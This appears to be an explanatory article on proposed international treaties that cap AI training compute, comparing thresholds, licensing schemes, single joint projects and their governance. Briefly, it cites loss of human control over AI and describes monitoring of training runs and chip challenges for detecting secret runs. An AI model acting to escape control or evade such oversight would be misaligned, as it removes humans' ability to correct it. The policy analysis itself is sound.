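# Limiting how many developers may train frontier AI under an international compute cap

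## What a cap on each training run does, and what it leaves open

An international compute cap is a proposed treaty limit on how much computation may go into training any one artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal settings using large amounts of data. Supporters want to delay systems that could escape human control, or help people build weapons, until someone knows how to make them safe. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several such treaties. Most specify how large a training run may be, but few specify how many organisations may train up to that size. Some writers would keep the number small through licences, national shares or a single joint project. Others would apply the same rule to everyone, or leave entry unrestricted.

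### Compute as a stand-in for capability

A per-run cap is a legal maximum, or ceiling, on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that may go into training any one model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in a training run measures the run's size. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware.

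Treaty drafters worry about a model's capability, and they use compute as a proxy for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Compute also loosely tracks capability. As computation, data and model size grow together, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law. Skill at real tasks improves less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

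Large runs also depend on hardware that very few firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the choke points: ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory. A regulator can therefore start tracking chips from a short list of factories.

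Training compute has become a weaker substitute for capability since 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its performance rises with the computation it uses while answering, which a cap on training does not limit, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They add that training compute is getting harder to define. Reinforcement learning after the main run now takes perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether to count computation spent on generating synthetic data or on a run that crashed and restarted.

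Drafters have handled these problems differently. Scher and colleagues count every process that optimises a model's parameters, and set a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. Anthony Aguirre's *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025) also limits the computing speed for running a model to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the full output of 100,000 leading chips. The proposals also use different units. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit ones.

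### The total that stays free

A per-run cap limits only the size of each training run. If N developers each carry out k runs a year under a cap of C FLOP, together they may use up to N × k × C FLOP a year. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP and two runs per developer, five developers may use up to 10^26 FLOP a year, and fifty may use up to 10^27.

The remaining limit is the world's supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each performed like an Nvidia H100, the standard reference chip in this literature, and were used only for training, they could complete about 25,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP every year. Many of those chips run models for users instead, so the practical figure is much lower, but still far more than a handful of developers would need.

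Many small runs do not add up to one large run if the accounting is sound. Otherwise, a developer could train one model up to the cap and use its output to train the next. Keep the Future Human proposes to prevent this by counting all the computation that causally contributed to a model, including the training of any larger model that supplied its data. The same rules exempt discarded trial models, so a developer with enough chips could train twenty models up to the cap and keep the best. Limiting the number of developers would not prevent this effect of k.

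A hundred runs by one developer use the same compute as one run each by a hundred developers. The two cases differ in how many organisations hold the resulting models and how many governments must supervise them.

### Why a low ceiling widens the field

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s (Scher and colleagues give 989 trillion). Training runs use only part of that capacity, and at 40 per cent utilisation each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 2,500 chips for 116 days. The chip-time needed is proportional to the cap. The prices below are calculated from Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, and the power figures from Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s.

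| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 116-day run | Cost of the chips | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 250 | $8 million | 0.25 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,500 | $78 million | 2.5 MW |
| 10^26 | 25,000 | $780 million | 25 MW |
| 10^27 | 250,000 | $7.8 billion | 250 MW |

Few organisations can spend $7.8 billion on chips for one project, but a great many firms and most governments can spend $78 million, and renting chips for four months costs less than buying them. Smaller projects can also use smaller data centres, which are far more common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1. Most of those hold no AI chips, and a developer must also pay for skilled staff, data and failed experiments, but a strict cap still pulls the leaders back to a level that many others can reach.

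Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten firms in the United States are frontier developers, meaning that they train at or close to the largest current scale. China has several more, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A reasonable guess for the world total is ten to twenty, depending on how far behind a developer can be and still qualify. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. Scher and colleagues think that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Without a cap, frontier development is therefore almost entirely concentrated in two countries, but this would not necessarily remain true under a cap of 10^24 or 10^25.

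### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

As Finke notes, better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap, even one set below the scale that developers commonly use today. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly five to fourteen months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a similar figure of nine months.

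At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, each FLOP would do about 23 times as much after three years. The interval runs from 6 times to about 150 times. A training run capped at 10^25 FLOP could then do what takes between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP now. That range may be too narrow, because the data behind it end in 2023, before reasoning models such as o1. A treaty that restricted research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, would presumably slow this progress.

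The usual remedy is to lower the ceiling over time. Miotti's treaty has its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and Keep the Future Human lets an international agency cut the limit to offset better algorithms. But to hold capability constant for three years at the central rate, the agency would have to lower a ceiling of 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23. About 110 H100s, costing around $3.4 million, could complete a run of that size in 116 days. The regulator must therefore either let capability at the ceiling rise or lower the ceiling to where far more organisations can reach it.

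### The ceilings on offer

The main proposals differ by a factor of a thousand on where an outright ban should begin. Some come from complete treaty texts. For others, the figures below rest on two surveys, the one by Koopmanschap and Barten and *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). These include the "Compute Pause Button" from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025); *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport; and Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC).

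| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Lower threshold (FLOP) and its effect | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21: developer must show safeguards | Treaty text |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22: prior approval and monitoring | Treaty text |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25: registration | The proposal itself |
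| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25: licensing | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None listed | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| TAISC | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^23: joint laboratory only | Scholefield and colleagues |

The bans with the lowest thresholds would prohibit training runs as large as those behind some existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the low threshold in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. By the chip arithmetic, anyone with 250 H100s could train up to a 10^24 FLOP limit, while reaching a 10^27 limit would take 250,000.

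### Four ways to limit who trains

A government or treaty body that wants to control more than C can use four instruments, which act on different parts of N × k × C.

A standards-based licence lets any applicant train if it meets set safety and security conditions. Meeting them costs money, which may reduce the number of developers, but N is still however many applicants qualify. With numerical licences, the regulator issues only a fixed number, so it can refuse a qualified applicant because none are left. This caps N but doesn't limit k unless the licence also limits the number of runs.

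Under a tiered cap, the per-run limit C differs between classes of state or developer. A quota gives a state or group of states a share of total permitted training compute, or of licences. A quota set in FLOP limits the holder's total training compute, and the holder may allocate it all to one developer or divide it among ten.

In a pooled project, several states jointly own and govern one developer in place of separate national or private ones. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an early version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil propose that leading countries first adopt national caps and that MAGIC then enforce a global one. According to Scholefield and colleagues, that scheme reserves development above 10^24 FLOP for the consortium, so it allows only one developer above that threshold and does not limit the number below it.

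Writers on AI policy often use the word "licensing" without saying which kind they mean, but it is usually the standards-based kind. In Keep the Future Human, the step labeled "US oversight and licensing" requires developers to register large runs and meet hardware requirements, but doesn't limit how many developers may do so. The essay also uses "license" to mean permission to run a set amount of computation on a chip before asking again. The draft by Scher and colleagues is harder to classify. It requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and either side may refuse. It doesn't set a number of developers, but the two governments could keep the number as small as they liked by withholding approval.

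### What the law does now

Existing laws impose duties on AI developers based on size. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and requires their developers to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as for the main run. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with the same threshold. In 2025 California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which covers models above 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have also tied duties to size.

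None of these laws sets a maximum number of developers. A firm that crosses the threshold takes on obligations regardless of how many others have already crossed it.

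## The view that only a few developers, or one joint project, should train near the ceiling

One argument for having few developers is that a government can monitor and guard one training site more thoroughly than fifty. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis argue that an AI system may improve rapidly during training, so testing the finished model comes too late. Somebody has to watch the run as it happens and be able to abort it.

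The AI industry's security is weak. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A company at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Levels 4 and 5, which should stop governments, would bring intrusive vetting, cramped windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. Such rules slow research and put off recruits, so a company is unlikely to adopt them unless its competitors have to as well.

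Competition has a similar effect on safety research, because a developer that spends months on a safer design may lose customers to one that doesn't. Miotti and Wasil, in *Taking control*, expect a single project to escape this pressure if a global compute cap holds everyone else back. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan from the research organisation Forethought, rests largely on the same argument. A monopoly could slow down at the most dangerous stage, when even a pause of a few months might be very valuable.

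Fewer developers also means fewer people deciding separately whether a model is safe to train or release, and one bad decision may be enough to cause a disaster. Belfield adds that in a joint project several governments would want to see the evidence, which makes a rash decision by one leader less likely. A single project could also share its results among its members. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis expect the first results to be scientific, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share.

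### Licences for a handful of firms

A government could try to get these advantages by licensing private firms. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

Under ControlAI's proposal, a firm that wants to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would first need its data centre to have a compute licence. Any cloud provider or data centre above 10^17 FLOP/s would need one, and the operator would have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities. About 100 H100s reach this threshold, and at 40 per cent utilisation they would take eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would therefore know about clusters that are far too small for a large run on their own but that somebody might combine.

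The firm then needs a training licence, because its run exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It must submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. The plan must match the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Another company that wants to build a product on the finished model needs an application licence. Approval is automatic unless the product makes the model significantly more capable.

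Some prohibitions apply to models of any size. Nobody may develop an AI system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment or improves other AI systems. Developing any AI system also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. The regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

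Belfield has a similar plan for domestic regulation that becomes stricter over time. Developers would at first only notify the government of a large run, then submit a safety case, and eventually wait for approval. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. One way to detect secret training runs is to send cryptographic challenges to chips at random, since a chip busy with such a run may not reply in time. Outside experts would test each model before release. A developer that refused to cooperate would be unable to buy enough advanced chips.

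Both schemes are standards-based, so neither limits the number of licences. *Keep the Future Human* and the treaty drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues set no number either. Proposals that do fix a number nearly always allow only one developer, a public or jointly owned project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis take this position, as do Miotti and Wasil, and Forethought. The closest any proposal comes to allowing a few developers is a fallback in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each choose their own scientific direction. They would all belong to the consortium, so they would not be competing firms.

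A regulator could still keep the number of developers small indirectly, by setting a very demanding standard. If a licence required protection at RAND's security level 5, few firms would qualify at first, and they would need help from their countries' intelligence services. But the number would grow as more firms learned to meet the standard, so a government that wanted at most five developers would need some other reason to refuse a sixth that qualified.

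### Three ways to reach a single project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would limit frontier training to a single developer by prohibiting large runs elsewhere. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any run above 10^24 FLOP. The authors think this requires no new domestic monitoring because the companies already record how much computing each customer uses. Later, members would keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that did not join or broke the rules.

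The consortium would start with models at the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the consortium would begin with models trained on 20 times the compute anyone else could use.

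Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies, and would build it in five phases:

1. The members agree on funding, location and private partners, and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips.
2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains one frontier model as a demonstration, with thorough testing throughout.
3. If that goes well, the members decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and another model.
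4. Chip companies sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. Other developers can join or make do with older chips.
5. The partnership accepts monitoring of the kind found in arms control treaties, to reassure China and other rivals.

The fourth phase replaces a legal ban. Belfield acknowledges that this phase would concentrate power further, taking the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The four projects are Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, together with the AI companies that rely on their data centres. This count excludes Chinese developers, who would stay outside the joint project, so the world would still have more than one project.

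Part of Belfield's argument depends on training runs continuing to grow. He thinks a run of about 10^29 FLOP will be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-class chips and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that price, only a few companies or alliances could compete, even if the law allowed more. A low per-run cap would remove this cost barrier, and only a deliberate restriction would then keep the number of developers small.

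Forethought combines the two methods in a plan called "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and pay one or more existing companies to do the work inside it. The project would train models on perhaps three or ten times as much compute as anyone would otherwise use, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down later. The plan therefore speeds up development at first, which its author accepts in exchange for more control. The plan is hard to reconcile with a low ceiling unless the project is exempt, and other writers object to any such exemption.

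### A joint project that adds a developer

The fourth proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), is for "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that have good researchers and some computing infrastructure, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, and several work at Oxford's AI governance institute. The paper argues that if these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data or cut off their access, but if they avoid those models, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

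Their solution is to share the cost of training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article by the same group, compares training a model to writing a book, and using the model to printing copies. A book costs the same to write however many readers it has, so it makes sense to write it only once. Similarly, countries can train one model together, and each can then run its own copies.

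The Blueprint projects these hardware costs, for one training run and one computing cluster:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The paper extends past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters, and warns that this method has significant limitations. The figures also leave out salaries, and a leading laboratory may do several such runs in a year.

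These countries are far behind in compute. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Their data show 1,079,000 H100 equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7 combined. These totals come from a dataset of GPU clusters and are far below the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, so the shares are more useful than the absolute numbers. The Jupiter supercomputer in Germany already has 24,000 GPUs, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

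Under a per-run cap, the gap would matter much less. Jupiter alone has about enough GPUs for a 116-day run of 10^26 FLOP, so the bridge powers could already train near most of the proposed ceilings. They would need to pool their resources only if the ceiling were close to 10^27 FLOP or there were no ceiling.

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include, for example, a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, so it is better evidence of where researchers have ties than of how many would move. They also think a shortage of leading researchers partly explains why Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having ample chips and data.

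The Blueprint does not propose that any American or Chinese developer stop, so its joint project would add one developer to those that exist now. The project could still reduce the number of developers under a low ceiling. If dozens of mid-sized countries could afford to train up to that ceiling, one joint project might replace many national ones.

### Members, votes and weights

The four proposals differ most in who controls the project and what everyone else receives.

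| | *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Belfield | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states; the US and China might lead | The US and democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth | Nine founders; other states and large companies may buy shares | States outside the US and China |
| Decisions | No voting rule | The US decides after consulting the others | Weighted votes, with 52% for the US | Left to the founders |
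| Model weights | No stated owner; work takes place in an isolated facility | Held centrally, or copied to licensed bodies in member states | Encrypted and divided among the founders | Founders choose; licensing to members is the working assumption |
| Non-members | Lose access to AI chips | Rivals excluded; terms for poorer countries left open | Benefits if they stop frontier training, exclusion from AI trade if not | May join as research partners |
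| Existing companies | May train only below the threshold | Become partners, or work with older chips | Train models under contract; may hold shares without votes | Build products on the shared model |

Forethought's voting rules are the most precise. The founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. The United States holds 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent is for sale.

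Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing the goals it is trained to follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If votes followed shares exactly, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass such a decision without anyone else. The allies could block some American decisions, but no coalition could pass a decision against the United States.

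Two technical measures are supposed to protect that veto. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. The leaders of every founding country would also have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Forethought proposes the encryption scheme only if it proves technically feasible. Without it, the host country could take over the buildings and ignore the vote.

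Belfield considered consensus, one vote per state and weighted voting, and thought each would risk either deadlock or the US government being outvoted, which would leave it little reason to join. In his partnership, the allies can only object or leave. They have some leverage because several of them are essential to the chip supply chain. But the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

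Countries outside the project would fare best under Forethought's terms. A state that agreed to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing". It would get cheap but restricted online access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the equity. Of the 10 per cent of equity reserved for these states, half would be divided equally and half in proportion to population.

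### Making decisions inside a single project

A single project needs a way to notice when it is about to make a serious mistake, because no competitor remains to do better. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis say little about this beyond requiring the consortium to stop when it cannot prove a model safe. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts to offer a more detailed design in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She considers a project run by the US government alone and takes no position on whether it should exist, but most of her suggestions would also suit an international one.

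Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities, and whenever effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. AI companies already use such triggers in their safety policies: OpenAI uses a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. Urgent reports could go through a channel like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies created to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

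Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse permission to train a new model or expand what a model may do. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Employees could object to a decision anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the objection. A team separate from the people responsible for reducing the probability of a catastrophe would estimate that probability at each checkpoint.

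These safeguards work only if the government obeys them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that a national project would be cautious, because its purpose would be to beat other countries. They rate its risk of misuse as low, since fewer people would have access to the models, but its risks of loss of control, war and permanent authoritarian rule as high. They rate light regulation of private firms as worse on misuse but better on war and authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgements, and both work at MIRI, which favours a halt to frontier development.

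### CERN, Airbus and Intelsat as models

Supporters of pooled projects often point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Accelerators became too expensive for one university and then for one small country, so governments shared the cost. CERN's members also built one machine at a time and could judge each before paying for the next, an approach Belfield copies in his third phase. Abecassis and colleagues like that CERN's members contribute in proportion to their means, and would scale access to models in the same way.

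CERN is a poor model for a joint AI project that has to keep secrets. Belfield points out that particle physics has little military use, so rival countries can work together at CERN, while advanced AI would be a prime target for spies. CERN is also a poor guide to keeping a monopoly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis cite its exclusive control of the Large Hadron Collider, but other countries are free to build a collider and don't because it is too expensive, whereas cost would not keep anyone out of training AI under a low compute cap.

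Airbus is a better fit for the Oxford Blueprint. European countries jointly entered the airliner market and successfully challenged American manufacturers, and nobody else had to stop making aircraft. Airbus therefore supports the claim that mid-sized countries can catch up together, but it doesn't show how to merge rivals into one project or how to protect a product that a thief can copy in full. Abecassis and colleagues accept that all such precedents would need major changes to keep pace with AI.

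Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) makes a detailed case for a less familiar example, the international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Voting shares were based on each member's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5 per cent.

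Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. The network reached every inhabited region in 1969, five years after the agreements.

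The United States had obtained these terms by promising to renegotiate them. New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the US share of votes at 40 per cent. They also began to transfer management from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system, to Intelsat itself, and allowed members to set up regional networks through an agreed procedure. Competition grew from the 1970s, first from domestic satellites, then from regional ones and fibre-optic cables. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

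Forethought concedes that AGI differs from satellites in several ways. AGI has greater military importance, private companies lead its development, and the United States depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites. The author thinks some of these differences strengthen the case, since allies with more to offer can ask for more in return.

Two other differences are more serious. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for little more than a decade and losing it did no great harm, but a safety monopoly fails if rivals reappear. Intelsat's renegotiation may also be harder to repeat. Forethought's draft treaty would replace its interim rules within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might have enough power from the technology to refuse a smaller share, whereas in 1969 it had no comparable reason to break its promise.

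### Slowness, talent and theft

International projects have a reputation for being slow. Belfield's preferred model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who received access according to how much they paid. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Forethought replies that an international project can get most of its benefits by giving allies a say in only a few decisions, while the United States manages daily business. Abecassis and colleagues would also let appointed managers act freely under the members' supervision.

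How much a joint project's slowness matters depends on who remains outside it. A Western partnership has to stay ahead of China, and Forethought lists falling behind as one of the drawbacks. The consortium proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would have no lawful competitor above the threshold and could in principle wait for years. But at the central estimate of algorithmic progress, developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would match the consortium's initial 20-fold advantage in about three years. The proposal includes lowering the threshold over time to prevent this.

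Researchers might also refuse to join, because the consortium would monitor their private lives, threaten them with prison for leaks and forbid them to work on similar projects after they left. Supporters reply that it would offer good salaries, computing power that nobody else can offer and a worthwhile purpose. Forethought expects leading American researchers to join an international project more readily than a purely national one, and to accept stricter security there. No one has tested this, and these researchers already have good salaries and plenty of computing power. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* also concedes that several different research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility, so it proposes several laboratories as a fallback. Belfield also worries about relying on a single approach to training.

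A single project would also put the most valuable model in one place. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis answer that governments can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 people working on it at its peak. But Belfield notes that several people passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Perhaps the most important was Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who came from an allied country's team. Belfield would therefore put the clusters in the United States under American security services, and points out that the country already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. Current companies are also easy targets, so one well-guarded site should be compared with several poorly guarded ones.

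That advantage shrinks if the project hands out copies of its models. Belfield's partnership might send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state, so that the models would be faster and cheaper to use there. He compares this to shipping nuclear fuel from a central enrichment plant to power stations, with international inspectors watching for diversion. Inspectors can weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, but they have no similar check for a stolen model, because copying it leaves the original in place.

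## The view that one limit should bind everyone equally

MAGIC and the joint project proposed by Forethought would each train models that the law forbids everyone else to train. Two other proposals would hold every developer to the same limit. One would ban all training above a fixed level. The other, Plan A, would let many companies keep training under a limit that the United States and China raise together. The two proposals differ on how long to hold AI back, whether to publish research and how many chips the world should have.

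### A ban without exemptions

The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 has the simplest ban. Members would prohibit developing, possessing or using "civilian or military" AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, so a government could not exempt its own armed forces. Taken literally, the ban would make it illegal to run GPT-4. Members would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an enforcement agency.

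In the accompanying policy paper, *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil urged the United States and Britain to adopt national caps immediately. They wanted most of the major AI powers to sign the treaty within a year of Britain's AI summit in November 2023, but no such treaty was signed in that time.

Scher and colleagues propose a much more detailed agreement. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. That may take decades. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argued that ASI built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so the treaty has to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

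The agreement sets three thresholds, listed in MIRI's *Summary*, and forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each threshold at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | 18 days |
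| 10^23 | Post-training (further training after a model's main run) may not exceed this | 6 months |
| 10^24 | No training run may exceed this | 5 years |

Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster would need years to break the main ban. The limit on post-training is easier to break in secret, because the same chips could exceed it in six months.

The authors set the main ban low because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect algorithms and data to improve before governments sign anything. Waiting for clearer signs of danger would make enforcement harder, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control who runs it, which is much more intrusive than controlling who trains models.

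Monitoring training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also help inspectors look for forbidden research. They would check that developers use only approved training methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had broken the research rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text discussed below, counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Without this rule, the owner of a model already trained with 10^26 FLOP could keep improving it in steps of 10^24 FLOP.

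The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally bad. But they calculate that without the ban, better algorithms would shrink the clusters that inspectors need to watch by a factor of three each year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. A single invention can also bring several years of these savings at once. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of normal progress. The ban would cover only research that leads towards ASI or undermines verification. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

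*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same thresholds but a different way of making decisions. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that ASI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

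Under this draft, an International Superintelligence Agency would receive the training code for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before the run starts. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may proceed, but the agency can extend this deadline any number of times. In an emergency, its director can change the thresholds immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless a 15-member council approves it.

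The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on this council, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. Each seat would carry one vote, and none would carry a veto. If everyone votes, eight votes would be enough to change a threshold, so the elected members could outvote the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

### The dilemma for an exempt consortium

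The treaty by Miotti and Wasil does not mention MAGIC, the exempt consortium in *Taking control*, and one reader of the draft objected to adding any such exemption. If training runs above the cap are safe, governments will want to carry them out for their own important projects and will have little reason to leave them to a consortium. If nobody can be sure that they are safe, the consortium should not carry them out either, because an AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous when an international organisation built it. The exemption would also be difficult to defend in public, because people are less likely to accept that a technology is too dangerous to develop if one group is still allowed to develop it.

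Defenders of a consortium can reply that the danger depends partly on how a developer works. A consortium with no competitors could spend a year testing one model and stop if it found a problem. A training run could therefore be acceptable for the consortium even if it would be reckless for a company racing against competitors.

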